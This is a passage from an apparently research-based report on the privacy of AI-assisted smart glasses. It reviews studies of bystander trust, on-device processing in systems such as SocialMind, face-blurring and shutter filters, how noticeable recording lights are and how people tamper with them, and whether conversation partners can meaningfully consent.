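| Number of turns in two minutes | 7.6 | 6.2 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant, and neither would be after a standard correction for testing four measures. The experimenter also knew when the assistant was on and may have tried harder. Still, most participants didn't seem to notice any difference, and the assistant did no obvious harm to the conversation. One student complained, though, that the subject had changed while he still had more to say, because the experimenter had followed new text that appeared.

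The partners' good ratings don't show that they would accept an assistant, since they didn't know when one was in use. The paper suggests that wearers may need to ask permission until such systems become familiar. The experiment can show only the effect of the advice, not of the headset, because the experimenter wore the headset in both conditions.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much people disclose to, trust, or feel rapport with someone wearing an assistant with a camera. Perera and colleagues asked about trust after their pub-quiz conversations, but both people in that study had the glasses, and the trust scale worked poorly.

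Psychologists have developed a method that would suit this question. In 2013, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein had pairs of strangers talk with either a phone or a notebook lying nearby. Pairs with the phone reported feeling less close, and they also reported less trust if the topic was meaningful. In 2021, Claudia Linares and Anne-Laure Sellier repeated the experiment and didn't find the effect. The result could differ for glasses, which point a camera at someone's face, but the failed replication is a good reason not to rely on any single small study, including those described here.

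### Do people stay guarded or get used to it?

Suppose a woman has lunch every week with a colleague who wears a social assistant, and she knows it has a camera. If people stay guarded when they are observed, she will still be leaving out stories about their manager six months later. If people get used to being observed, she will be careful at the first few lunches and then talk as she did before.

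There is some evidence that people get used to devices. *Working in Extended Reality in the Wild* (2024) describes people who worked in public places wearing augmented-reality and virtual-reality headsets. Some regulars at a cafeteria watched them with interest at first but no longer stared on later visits. The researchers see this as a possible sign of growing acceptance. However, the regulars only shared a room with the wearers, and someone who no longer stares at a headset may still not want to confide in the person wearing it. Six bystanders in the same study wondered whether they were being observed.

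One man in the Otago discussions expected glasses to follow the path of smartphones, which people once distrusted and now use with an accepted etiquette. Another participant found the outcome concerning but thought ordinary people wouldn't have a say and it "would just be the way it is". In ten years, both men might behave the same way around a wearer, even though only the first had come to accept the glasses.

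A six-month study of ten volunteer households in Helsinki found a similar split between behaviour and opinion. Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues installed cameras and microphones in the homes, and concluded in 2012 that people can gradually get used to surveillance even if they oppose it. The residents had also changed what they did to keep some things private. A visitor at the end of the study might have wrongly thought that they had forgotten the cameras.

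Short trials can't show which theory is right, because both predict some unease in the first 15 minutes and differ on what happens in later weeks. The AR Spectacles' battery lasted about 15 minutes with the filters running, and the conversations in the *ChatAR* experiment took two minutes. Even the Otago participants, whose whole session took over an hour, encountered the glasses in public only once.

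The tasks also make wariness hard to detect. Guarded people hold things back, but listing what to take into the desert involves nothing they would want to hide, and the personal facts in the Otago study belonged to invented characters. A partner could have been extremely wary in either study and performed as well as someone with no worries.

Informed volunteers also differ from the people a wearer would meet. They agreed to come, so the most uncomfortable people had probably stayed away. Several of Chung and colleagues' participants also said they trusted the university to keep them safe, and that trust makes volunteers look more relaxed than they would be with a stranger in a bar. However, 59% of the Otago participants had never used AR glasses, and a new device can be more distracting than it would be after a month. These effects bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows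 which is larger.

Following wearers for months would help show whether people get used to the glasses only if researchers also followed those who stop spending time with the wearer. A colleague who dislikes the camera can start having lunch with somebody else. The people who remain would seem comfortable with the glasses, and the wearer could honestly report that everyone had got used to them.

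## What does processing on the device protect, and does it put people at ease?

Someone talking to a person who wears smart glasses can't see where the images of her face go. Yang and colleagues designed SocialMind to analyse those images on the glasses, so that no video has to travel to a server. Engineers call this on-device processing, a term that usually also covers work done on the wearer's phone. On-device processing protects a stranger in the background far better than the person the wearer is talking to.

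### One frame and one sentence

Suppose a student wearing SocialMind is explaining his research to a professor, and she frowns and says, "I'm not sure I follow."

The camera takes a picture of her. On the glasses, MediaPipe and the small models that follow it turn the picture into points and then into the label "frowning". Yang and colleagues describe both steps as local, but in their description of the prototype, a server program does the labelling. They add that most of this program could run on the glasses instead. In the server version, the picture stays on the glasses, but the mesh of points, which records the shape of her face, is sent to the server.

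The glasses also compare her face with those of people the student has met before. This step runs locally in either version.

Meanwhile, the microphones pick up her sentence. The glasses reduce the sound to features, numbers that describe it, and Microsoft's Azure speech service produces the text. Yang and colleagues write that they process audio locally, but they don't specify what Microsoft receives. Azure's recognition normally runs on Microsoft's servers. If it does so here, Microsoft must receive enough to recover her words.

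The software then combines her words, the label, any notes from earlier meetings and a description of the situation into one text prompt. A language model on a remote computer reads the prompt and writes the advice, for example that the student should explain his point again.

| Information | Where the work happens | What leaves the glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's face and hands | Glasses, or partly a server | A label such as "frowning", and possibly the points behind it |
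| Match with earlier partners | Glasses | The notes about her, if her face matches |
| Speech | Glasses, then Azure | Enough to produce a transcript |
| Vibration of the frame | Server | A reading every 300 milliseconds, which shows when the wearer speaks |
| Advice | Remote language model | Transcript, labels and notes, all as text |

### What the partner still gives away

Keeping the video on the glasses protects people because a company cannot leak or review footage it never received. Workers in Kenya reviewed footage from Meta's glasses, which they could not have done if the video had stayed on the device. People in the background benefit most, since SocialMind draws no conclusions about them. If the glasses delete each frame after use, little remains of a stranger at the next table unless the microphones recorded her voice.

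The professor's words do leave the glasses. A ten-minute talk produces at most about 1,500 words, or 9 kilobytes of text, which is less than a small photograph. The glasses send text without waiting for the end of a sentence, so it includes sentences she never finished. If she starts to criticise a colleague and then stops herself, the glasses may already have sent the criticism.

The system also sends the language model its conclusions about her mood and, afterwards, the whole conversation, so that the model can write notes about her. Yang and colleagues don't say where the system stores these notes. Even if the glasses store them, the remote model receives them each time the student meets her again.

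SocialMind sends less text to the model by reusing old advice, but this requires it to store more of what both people said. In a test on simulated conversations, with 200 saved entries, the software found a match 36.3% of the time.

Running the language model on the wearer's own equipment would be a more complete solution. Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download, scored only slightly below GPT-4o, the best model they tried. A university or clinic could run it on its own server, so no outside company would read the text. The glasses couldn't run it because they have 6 gigabytes of memory, and a model of that size needs about 35 even when heavily compressed. Smaller models have improved since those tests, so a phone might now be able to do the job, though it would use more battery.

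Even then, the wearer would receive the information. On-device processing keeps it from the company, but the wearer is often a friend or colleague, and Lee and colleagues' respondents minded sharing information with those people more than with an app's own server.

Whether this counts as a privacy problem depends on the definition. *Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality While Protecting the User Experience* (Corbett, David-John and colleagues, 2023) borrows one from software security, under which a violation requires private information to enter a program and then leave it. Analysing a face and keeping the result on the device is not a true violation. By this definition, SocialMind's face matching is acceptable and its transcripts are the problem. Perera and colleagues' interviewees used a different test when they complained about how much their partner could see. A student who reads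 "frowning" in his lens learns that his partner is frowning, even if all the processing happened on the device.

The security definition also shows why local analysis isn't enough. Corbett and colleagues describe research in which a malicious app collects camera frames, infers a person's age or gender, and sends out the result. Such an app never has to upload a picture.

### Two watts and seventy minutes

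On-device processing drains a battery that has to be light enough to wear. SocialMind draws just under 2 watts, about as much as an ordinary camera app, and runs for up to 70 minutes, which implies a battery of about 2.3 watt-hours. A typical phone holds 15 or more. The runtime covers a meeting or two, but the wearer can't yet leave the assistant on all day. Yang and colleagues didn't measure a version that uploads its video, so the figures don't show how much of the power goes to local processing.

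On the device, tracking the face and hands takes up to 70 milliseconds, and retrieving saved advice takes about 50. The remote language model takes 2.8 seconds on average to reply. People in conversation usually start answering about a fifth of a second after the other person stops, so advice that arrived 2.8 seconds later would often be useless.

Sending unfinished sentences makes the advice quick enough to use because the model can start working early, and over 90% of the 20 volunteers found the delay acceptable. But it also transmits remarks the partner may decide not to finish. A fast model on the device would remove the reason for sending them.

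### Blocking out faces before the upload

Some assistants do need to send pictures, for example when the wearer asks an AI model about the scene in front of them. Software on the device can detect each face, draw a box around it, and blur or cover the pixels inside before sending the picture. Any face the software misses stays visible in the picture it sends.

Covering a face protects it better than blurring it. In 2016, Richard McPherson and colleagues trained neural networks that could often tell which of a set of known people was behind a blurred or pixelated face. But Seong Joon Oh and colleagues showed in the same year that, even when faces were hidden, software could often recognise people from their bodies and surroundings if it had seen a few labelled pictures of them. A conference badge would make recognising someone even easier.

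Google will soon sell glasses with a filter of this kind. It developed them with Samsung and two eyewear brands, and they are due on sale on 10 December, with prices starting at $395. Google announced the filter on 12 November 2026 in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026). When the wearer uses the camera to ask Google's Gemini assistant a question, the glasses hide the faces of people nearby before sending the image. The glasses don't hide faces in photos and videos that the wearer saves, according to *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN story published by KSL.

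Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* that Google keeps these images out of the wearer's Gemini history, AI training and ad targeting, and encrypts the data on the glasses and on its way to the phone or cloud. The encryption stops eavesdroppers from reading the data, but the recipient can still read it. Google hasn't yet brought Private AI Compute, its specially secured system for cloud processing, to the glasses. Pogorelec describes the face redaction as a design intention and advises testing it before allowing the glasses into a room with sensitive material.

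The filter suits questions about a menu or a street sign, where the people in the picture are irrelevant, but a social assistant needs the face. If the glasses covered the professor's face before any software read it, SocialMind would lose her expression and the face match that finds her notes. It would still detect her hands, and it could estimate her distance from the size of the covered patch. But facial expressions were the cue that respondents to its developers' questionnaire noticed most often.

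Google's other choices would also hinder a social assistant. Its microphones focus on the wearer's voice by default, but a social assistant has to hear the partner. Google Play bans apps that use the glasses' camera to identify faces in real time, which would seem to rule out SocialMind's face matching. Izadi told CNN that Google has no plans to add facial recognition.

Developers could let the software read the face first and cover it afterwards. SocialMind already does something similar by reading the partner's face on the glasses and sending on a text label. This protects her picture, but her mood still leaves the glasses.

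### Telling the partner from passers-by

Another solution is to hide everyone except the conversation partner from the software. Corbett and colleagues give the example of a person with Alzheimer's disease whose glasses display the names of relatives. The software needs an image of a brother's face to name him, but it doesn't need to analyse the other patients in the room.

*BystandAR* (Corbett, David-John and colleagues, 2023) presents a filter that sorts the people in view into subjects, whom the wearer is interacting with, and bystanders. It does this using the wearer's gaze and voice, which the team calls very good signs of that interaction in a conference poster on the system. The filter then protects the bystanders in both the camera images and the depth data, which record how far away things are. The sorting and protection happen on the device, before any unprotected data about bystanders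 goes elsewhere.

In early results, the filter protected more than 98% of bystanders and kept more than 96% of the data about subjects available, according to Virginia Tech's *New tech addresses augmented reality’s privacy problem* (2024). It ran at 52.6 frames a second, about 17 times the rate at which SocialMind tracks faces. Losing 4% of the partner's data would hardly matter to a social assistant, since it would get another frame a third of a second later.

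The remaining 2% of bystanders could matter more. If the filter missed a stranger in 2% of frames, and she stayed in view for a ten-minute conversation recorded at three frames a second, 36 frames would show her face. One clear frame could be enough to identify her. If the filter instead missed the same people every time, one stranger in fifty would have no protection.

The method also needs a camera that tracks the wearer's eyes, which many glasses lack. Corbett and colleagues' overview lists eight devices, and the five with eye tracking are all headsets. The two that look most like glasses, Google Glass Enterprise Edition 2 and the Xreal Air, don't have it.

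The main difficulty for a conversation partner is how the filter identifies subjects. Corbett and colleagues define a subject as someone the wearer intends to interact with and who has consented in some form to being captured. Gaze and voice are evidence of interaction but not of consent. The software would treat a professor who answers a student's question as a subject even if she doesn't know the glasses have a camera, so BystandAR could work perfectly and still not protect her.

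### Closing a shutter in sensitive moments

Filters that alter an image still require the camera to capture it. *PrivacEye* (Steil, Koelle and colleagues, 2018) instead used a small motor to move a lid over the lens in sensitive situations. The prototype was a head-worn eye tracker with one camera pointed at the wearer's eye and another at the scene, connected to a laptop in a backpack.

While the lid is open, software uses the scene image and the wearer's eye movements to judge whether the situation is sensitive, and closes the lid if it is. The closed lid blocks the scene camera, so the software then uses only the eye camera to judge when the sensitive moment has passed. It reopens the lid when the wearer's eye movements change in a way that suggests a new situation.

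Steil and colleagues trained and tested the software on recordings of students going about their day on a university campus. Seventeen of the students reviewed their own recordings, about 70 hours in total, and rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate it was to have a camera in each scene. The researchers counted the two lowest ratings as sensitive.

When Steil and colleagues trained the software on two of a student's recordings and tested it on a third, it was right about 73% of the time. That is better than always giving the more common answer, but below the 90% they think a consumer product should exceed. When they trained it on 16 students and tested it on the seventeenth, it did no better than that baseline. Similar students had rated similar situations differently, so each new wearer would first have to label hours of their own recordings.

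If the lid closes needlessly, the wearer loses the camera's help for a while, but if it stays open when it should close, the camera sees what the wearer wanted to hide. The software had particular trouble with password entry, which lasts only a few seconds and was rare in the recordings. It also opened and closed the lid more often than the students' ratings warranted, and the frequent movement might distract a conversation partner.

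The ratings came from the wearers, so the software learned when they thought a camera was inappropriate. A conversation partner might disagree. If she mentions an illness, the wearer might look at her as attentively as he did when they were discussing the weather. His eye movements might not change, so the lid might stay open. If it did close, a social assistant could not see her expression when a tactful reply mattered most, though its microphones could go on listening.

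### Letting the wearer hide groups of objects

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *VisGuardian* that blocking the whole camera view hides too much in a home, where sensitive objects sit next to ones the assistant needs to see. They built a filter that covers only the sensitive objects and that the wearer can adjust.

VisGuardian searches each frame for objects such as documents, screens, driving licences, underwear and people, and covers the sensitive ones by default. The wearer sees a box around each object and can select one to hide or reveal it. A menu then offers to do the same to everything of the same type, everything equally sensitive, or everything nearby. VisGuardian remembers the choice until new objects appear or the wearer changes it. Zhang and colleagues cover objects completely because this takes little computing and because earlier research had found that users think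 it clearer than partial blurring.

VisGuardian needs 14 milliseconds to process a frame and adds 1.7% to the battery used per hour. Its accuracy score is 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.41 to 0.57 for three other detection systems. The score reflects both missed objects and false alarms, so it isn't the share of objects found, but it does mean that mistakes are common. After a false alarm, the wearer has to take a moment to uncover the object. If the software misses a bank statement, the app receives it, and the wearer may not notice because nothing marks the objects that the software missed.

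Zhang and colleagues compared VisGuardian with a slider that sets one overall level of privacy and with a system that hides objects one at a time. In a simulated home, 24 people tried all three on tasks that included social situations. They set permissions significantly faster with VisGuardian and preferred it.

All these users wore the device themselves and were protecting a home from an app. A guest at dinner would depend on the host's choices. To get advice about one guest, the host would have to uncover that guest's face, and choosing "same type" could uncover the faces of everyone else at the table.

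### Being told that the images stay on the glasses

Researchers have built these protections more often than they have tested whether knowing about them makes people more comfortable. The 22 people in SocialMind's survey who refused to continue a conversation might have answered differently if they had known that the images would stay on the glasses, but Yang and colleagues do not report asking about this. *EvaluatAR* (2026), a framework for comparing bystander protections across AR devices, suggests that methods for testing them are still being developed. Wang and colleagues cite studies of how people perceive techniques for obscuring others in AR, but whether people believe a claim about where software runs is a separate question.

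*GlanceAR* (2026) tested a phone attachment whose reflectors let the phone's sensors detect obstacles while the user walks. The eleven people who tried it worried little about their own data, particularly when the processing stayed on the phone. But nine of them agreed that they would feel uncomfortable seeing somebody else use it in public, and one feared that harassers could use such reflectors to photograph people secretly. Knowing about the local processing evidently didn't reassure them about other users. The study had no comparison group that was told something different, so it can't show whether the information helped.

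Information about protections also seems to help. In their overview, Corbett and colleagues, drawing partly on the survey by O'Hagan and colleagues, report that bystanders' views are generally negative, especially before they learn how a privacy technology might protect them. In the corridor study with blind wearers, people were much more comfortable with a device that used an image once than with one that recorded. Both findings suggest that people care what happens to the data and believe researchers' descriptions of it. They may be less willing to believe a colleague who says "don't worry, it all stays on the glasses."

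Research on other technologies is mixed on whether such protections reassure people. In 2020, Aiping Xiong and colleagues reported online experiments about sharing data with a health app. People understood a privacy technique better when they were told its consequences rather than how it worked. They were also more willing to share data when their own device scrambled it before sending it. Sergej Dechand and colleagues interviewed users of messaging apps before and after WhatsApp introduced end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading messages. Although the app told users about the encryption, they didn't trust it, and they generally believed that no technology could stop a skilled attacker.

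A partner has good reason to doubt such a promise, because she can't check it. SocialMind sends less than 100 kilobytes a second over an encrypted connection, but that is enough for compressed low-resolution video, so even an expert measuring the traffic couldn't rule out that the glasses were uploading pictures. A company can also withdraw such a protection. Amazon once let owners of some Echo speakers keep their voice recordings on the device, while still sending a transcript to its servers, much as SocialMind does, but it removed the option in March 2025.

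A physical barrier is easier to check. Steil and colleagues interviewed 12 students about their shutter, and all valued being able to see whether the camera was on. Seven said it made them feel safer than current smart glasses did, three thought it would resist hackers better than a light, and four compared it to taping over a laptop camera. The students were judging a prototype shown to them by its makers, and they mostly spoke as possible users. Five also worried that the device might be secretly recording sound, which a shutter cannot prevent.

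## Do recording lights tell people that they are being watched?

Makers of camera glasses mostly rely on a small recording light on the front of the frame to show other people when the camera is in use. The light helps a conversation partner only if she can see it and knows what it means. It also has to come on whenever the camera is capturing her, and the wearer shouldn't be able to cover or disable it.

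In 2018, Marion Koelle and colleagues suspected that the status lights on body-worn cameras fell short in all four respects. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in Koelle's study found the lights too subtle and preferred a physical shutter.

The recording light on Meta's 2021 Ray-Ban Stories measured 0.9 millimetres, and European privacy regulators warned the company that it was too small, according to a *Daily Beast* article that EPIC (2023) excerpted. The 2023 Ray-Ban Meta has a 2-millimetre light that blinks, according to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025). If those figures are diameters, the newer light has about five times the area.

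### How many people notice a light?

Meta (2026) says it tested the light extensively so that people can see it even during the day, but gives no figure for how many people notice it. The tester in Tom's Guide's *This is the blink-and-you'll-miss-it sign that Meta glasses are recording* found it bright enough to notice in daylight. But when Brian X. Chen took 200 photos and videos in public, nobody looked at the light, according to Pixel Envy. Unlike the tester, the people around Chen probably didn't know where to look.

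The 15 wearers in the diary study by Bhardwaj and colleagues said that glare, distance, crowds and unfamiliarity could keep others from noticing or understanding the recording light. As Gao and colleagues point out, these were wearers' impressions, and the study did not measure how many bystanders noticed the light.

No published experiment appears to have counted how many people notice the recording light on camera glasses. The closest one, *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), tested laptop webcams. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues recruited 98 people for what they described as a study of how people perform tasks on a computer. Participants spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk. At a random moment the webcam recorded them for ten seconds, and a blue light came on beside the lens. They then did a short test on paper in front of the same laptop, and the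 webcam recorded them again.

| What participants did | During the computer task | During the paper task |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the light or webcam unprompted | 27.6% | 0% |
| Picked "a light turned on" from a list | 44.9% | 5.1% |
| Picked "the webcam began recording" from a list | 33.7% | 5.1% |
| Looked at the webcam, judging by the footage | 48.9% | 4.3% |

A conversation partner who looks at the wearer's eyes is looking close to the light, like someone working on a laptop. A stranger at the next table is like someone writing on paper near the laptop, whose attention is elsewhere. If the comparison holds, about half of partners and hardly any bystanders would notice a light on glasses. The comparison is loose because a partner sits further from the light than a laptop user does and may already be curious about the glasses.

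During the computer task, everyone who looked at the webcam did so within four seconds, and 72% of them looked immediately, so people seem to react to the light coming on. A conversation partner who sits down after filming starts would not see the light come on, although Meta's light keeps blinking throughout a video and blinks only briefly for a photo.

In a follow-up experiment, Portnoff and colleagues added symbols that filled the laptop's screen, and 93% of people noticed them while doing a task on the computer and 59% while doing one on paper. Glasses have no outward-facing surface as large as a laptop screen.

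### What the light means to a stranger

Of the 44 webcam participants who picked the light from the list, 20 didn't also report that the camera had recorded them. Some may have understood and ticked only one answer, so this probably overstates the confusion. But in an online survey by the same team, 19 of 492 webcam owners said the light had come on when they weren't using the camera, and 18 of them put it down to normal behaviour or human error. The other had a virus that demanded a ransom. Most strangers know far less about the light on somebody else's glasses than these people knew about their own webcams.

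Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at EPIC, told the *Daily Beast* that people "see little lights on people's devices all the time", so they have little reason to wonder about one more. Friends may be more curious. One owner of Snap's older Spectacles kept hearing questions about the light in his clips. His glasses had a ring of LEDs, which is harder to overlook than a dot. His friends didn't know what the ring meant, but they noticed it and could ask him.

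In August 2026, Meta updated its glasses and launched a campaign to teach the public what the recording light means, Outlook Business reported.

### What people would add to a light

In a Chinese survey by Wang and colleagues, 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers said recording lights are sufficient, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper describes the lights as "deemed inadequate by two-thirds of participants", which slightly overstates the result. About 61% of the whole sample didn't call them sufficient, and some of those people may have chosen the middle of the five-point scale.

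The respondents could choose several reasons for doubt and several additional signals.

| | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| **Why a light may fail** | | |
| Too small and easy to overlook | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| Invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| Meaningless to people who don't know it | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| Easy to cover on purpose | 41.3% | 30.6% |
| **What they would add** | | |
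| A sound | 71.7% | 58.6% |
| A stronger visual signal | 60.8% | 47.4% |
| An alert on nearby phones | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| The wearer saying it aloud | 34.5% | 59.7% |
| Nothing, a light is enough | 6.1% | 18.5% |

The first and last results look inconsistent, because 41.3% of bystanders called the lights sufficient but only 6.1% thought a light was enough by itself. So at least 85% of the bystanders who called the lights sufficient also wanted something more, as did nearly half of the wearers who called them sufficient. These people may have used "sufficient" to mean little more than "acceptable for now".

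Respondents in this survey had already read what the light signals and did not have to notice one themselves, so those who called it meaningless to strangers were giving an opinion that other people would be confused. That opinion fits the results of the webcam experiment. People who knew smart glasses better rated the lights as more adequate, but even current users rated them near the middle of the scale.

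Wearers and bystanders disagreed most about having the wearer announce the recording aloud, which wearers were 25 points more likely to choose. A spoken warning works only if the wearer remembers and is willing to give it, while a sound or phone alert would work without the wearer's cooperation. Bystanders were also more worried that someone would cover the light. Both differences suggest that wearers trust themselves more than bystanders trust them.

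Meta's glasses play a shutter sound for the wearer, but the company says it isn't practical to make that sound audible at a distance. This argument is weaker for a conversation partner, who is usually within a metre or two and would hear a quiet click. Phones sold in Japan and South Korea have long made a shutter sound that their owners can't easily turn off.

A sound would be harder to use with a social assistant. SocialMind can capture three images a second, and a click for each one would make it hard to hold a conversation. A single chime when the assistant starts would be bearable, like the announcement in video-call software that recording has started, but anyone who joined the conversation later wouldn't hear it.

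Google has explored phone alerts. Juston Payne, one of its product directors, told CNN in a story published by KSL that it is difficult to build a system that helps people without flooding them with notifications. He also thought an alert could be "weirdly disempowering", because the person who receives it may not know what to do next. Outside developers already offer apps that detect nearby smart glasses.

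Bukhari and colleagues looked for signals that would reach people who are distracted, facing away or unable to see well. Eight people who knew the field produced five designs:

- a large outward-facing screen with a message such as "Recording in Progress"
- a similar screen with a live view of what the camera sees and the faces it captured in the past minute
- an alert on every phone nearby
- an alert only on the phone of a person the wearer is looking at
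- a light and a tone that grow stronger once the device starts recording, and again if it detects a bystander

Seven students then read descriptions of these designs, without seeing a working device, and rated how useful each would be in eight scenes, such as filling in a form at a bank. They rated both screens poorly, and found the alert triggered by the wearer's gaze most useful in six of the scenes. The researchers had calculated that they needed 28 participants for a proper statistical test, so the ratings offer ideas more than evidence. Still, the students' doubts about a bright screen suggest that a 2-millimetre lamp may not work well either.

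The gaze alert would also suit a passer-by better than a conversation partner. A wearer looks at the partner most of the time, so the partner's phone would keep buzzing, and she would have to look away from the conversation to find out why.

### Wearers want a signal that nobody stares at

The wearers studied by Bhardwaj and colleagues were torn between a conspicuous signal and a discreet one. The people around them can be just as divided, because they want a conspicuous signal when they would otherwise miss the camera but resent it when they have already seen the camera. In the study by Bukhari and colleagues, students gave the design with the growing light and tone an average preference score of 3.9 when they imagined being distracted. The score was 2.7 when they imagined being attentive, and one student called the design an "unnecessary disturbance" in that situation.

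Wang and colleagues found the same problem when they interviewed ten pairs, each with a researcher or designer and an experienced user. They concluded that signals which inform bystanders inevitably disrupt social interaction. The 58.6% of wearers who supported a sound in the survey may have underestimated this, since most of them had never used smart glasses and none had to hear the sound during a meal.

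### Can a wearer defeat the light?

Some wearers try to record without a signal by covering or damaging the light. Since 2023, Meta's glasses have blocked photos and videos when they detect that the light is covered. Some owners modified or destroyed the light, so in July 2026 Meta announced an update that disables the camera when the glasses detect physical damage. On 27 August it announced another update because people had found a way around the check for a covered light, which ran only when a recording started. The camera now also stops if somebody covers the light during a recording, according to *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* (Kuo, 2026).

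Alex Himel, a Meta vice president, argued that only "a tiny minority" of people try to get around the protections and that the effort this takes shows the protections work. Kuo disputes the second claim, citing an August Engadget report that a cheap product still defeated the check. His more basic objection is that the glasses check themselves and belong to the person who wants to defeat the check. Apple has applied for a patent on a different approach, in which a protected part of the device plays a warning sound and a separate microphone confirms that it played. No product uses it yet.

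Google announced its own tamper detection during the summer but hadn't yet confirmed that tampering would disable the camera, according to eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain*. The design it described in November blocks capture when sensors detect a covered or altered light. As with the face filter, Pogorelec advises testing this before relying on it.

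Google's terms also forbid wearers from covering the light or recording people without permission, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks these terms. It bans advertisements for products that hide recording lights, and apps on Google Play may not change how the light behaves. Meta removes posts and listings that offer tampering services and takes legal action against the sellers. These measures should deter casual misuse, though neither company has published how many altered glasses are in use. New York's court system decided not to depend on lights and banned camera eyewear from more than 1,240 courthouses in July 2026.

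### The light can be off while the camera is working

All of these safeguards help ensure that the light comes on when the device saves a photo or video, but a social assistant may save neither. The table shows when the lights come on, according to the companies' descriptions and Pogorelec's account of Google's.

| What the wearer does | Ray-Ban Meta (2023) | Meta's later glasses | Google's glasses |
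|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a photo to keep | On | Brief blink | On |
| Films a video to keep | On | Blinks throughout | On |
| Asks the AI about the scene | On | Off | Apparently off |

According to Meta's 2025 paper, the light on its newer glasses comes on only for "active capture", meaning photos and videos that the wearer saves for later or streams. It does not come on when AI features use the camera to answer a question. On the 2023 model, the light comes on for every use of the camera, which Meta attributes to the way the device is built. The older glasses therefore give a conversation partner more information about when the camera is in use.

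Google's light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery. When the wearer asks Gemini a question, the company relies on its face filter instead, which suggests that the light stays off. eWeek had warned in July that Google's wording might not cover live Gemini analysis that saves no photo.

Meta gives two reasons for keeping the light off during AI requests. First, people may want to know about a photo because the wearer could share it, whereas a wearer who asks for a menu translation has no interest in the diners behind the menu. Second, if the light blinked during every AI request, people might stop noticing it, even when someone was filming them. The second reason is plausible because people learn to ignore frequent signals, but Meta's paper has no data on how quickly that happens with glasses.

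Neither reason fits a social assistant very well, because the wearer isn't asking about a menu and the software analyses the partner's face. If SocialMind ran on glasses that followed Meta's rule, it could capture her face for a whole conversation, keep only text, and never trigger the light. Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair* says the glasses automatically blur faces when the wearer asks the AI about a scene, but the developer of a social assistant would have to turn off the blurring. The partner would then have neither protection unless the maker also changed the rule for the light.

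According to the same page, Meta doesn't save these images to the wearer's gallery. That doesn't rule out a copy elsewhere, so even the wearer can't conclude from an empty gallery that nobody kept the picture.

A lit lamp on Meta's newer glasses is good evidence that the wearer is taking a photo or filming. An unlit lamp doesn't show that the camera is off, though most people would probably assume so. Portnoff and colleagues describe a similar mistake with web browsers, where people often think the padlock icon marks a trustworthy site, when it shows only that the connection is secure. Meta's campaign could encourage the wrong assumption about glasses. One of its Los Angeles billboards follows a line about capturing the moment with "the light lets everyone around you know when you do". Someone who has learned this and sees no light would feel safer than someone who had never heard of the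 light.

The gap may soon matter beyond research prototypes. Wearers of Meta's current glasses must press a button or speak a command to take a photo or video (Fortune, 2026). In July 2026, according to Biometric Update, the Financial Times reported that Meta was developing a "super sensing" prototype that could collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds, potentially without turning on the recording light. Meta may never sell it, and it would still capture images of people far less often than SocialMind does.

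Makers could instead connect the light to the sensor. The Magic Leap 2, an AR headset, has a small front light that comes on whenever its outward-facing sensors are in use, and most webcam lights work similarly because they share a connection with the camera. This isn't foolproof, since researchers once got the cameras on some older Mac laptops to record with the light off. To keep people from tuning out the signal, a maker could use one pattern for analysis and another for filming. The fifth design in the study by Bukhari and colleagues does this, with a small light when the camera is only on and a larger blinking one when it records.

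With a social assistant, such a light would stay on for the whole conversation. The partner might stop noticing it after a few minutes, but by then she would know about the camera. She still wouldn't know whether the software was reading her expression, looking up her name or doing nothing with the images. One of the students who judged the "Recording in Progress" screen complained that it leaves out "what or who or for how long", and a small light can convey even less. She also couldn't be sure whether the microphones were on, because Meta and Google describe their lights as signals for photos and video, and an assistant that only listened would have no reason to turn them on.

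## Can people give or refuse consent during a conversation?

The simplest way to seek consent is to ask. A wearer could say, "My glasses suggest things for me to say. They read your face, and they send your words to an AI service. Is it all right if I leave them on?" Asking takes about twelve seconds, needs no extra equipment and tells the partner more than a recording light can. To be honest with the partner, a SocialMind wearer would also have to mention that the assistant keeps notes for their next meeting, which is probably the detail wearers would least want to disclose.

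Asking is useful only if the partner can say no, and people find that hard. In 2019, Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns asked visitors to a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over so that a researcher could search them in another room. Of 103 people, 100 did so. Most people who only imagined the request thought that a reasonable person would refuse it. In a second experiment, telling participants that they were free to refuse didn't significantly reduce the number who agreed.

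Those visitors were dealing with a stranger they would never have to see again. Saying no to a friend can sound like an accusation, especially if the friend has just explained that the glasses help with anxiety. Saying no to a manager may affect the next appraisal. Asking for permission gives people who would otherwise stay silent a chance to object, but they still have to do it face to face.

No published study appears to have measured how often people refuse a friend or manager who asks to keep camera glasses on. The phone experiment suggests that questionnaires overestimate refusals, so some of the 22 people who rejected image capture in SocialMind's survey would probably agree if the wearer asked in person.

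A wearer can make refusing easier by asking in a message before the meeting, since Roghanizad and Bohns found in 2017 that people agree to requests far more often in person than by email. The wearer can also ask while the glasses are still in their case, so that the other person can refuse without making the wearer take them off.

### Ten pairs rate twelve protections

Researchers have proposed many technical alternatives to asking for consent. After their survey, Wang and colleagues compared twelve of these protections in a second study, interviewing ten pairs of people. Each pair had a researcher or designer who works on how people use technology and a person who had used camera glasses for some time. Over about two hours, the pairs read descriptions of the protections and looked at pictures and mock-ups. Each person rated every protection from 1 to 7 on how well it protects privacy, how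 convenient and socially acceptable it is, and how much trust it creates. The pairs then discussed their ratings and ranked the protections for different kinds of places.

Wang and colleagues found a trade-off in each of the four groups of protections.

| Who or what does the work | Protections | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer's glasses | Ring of lights, sound, outward-facing display, message to nearby phones | Visibility and disruption |
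| The person on camera | Hand gesture, worn marker, preference broadcast by phone, request to allow or deny on the phone | Empowerment and burden |
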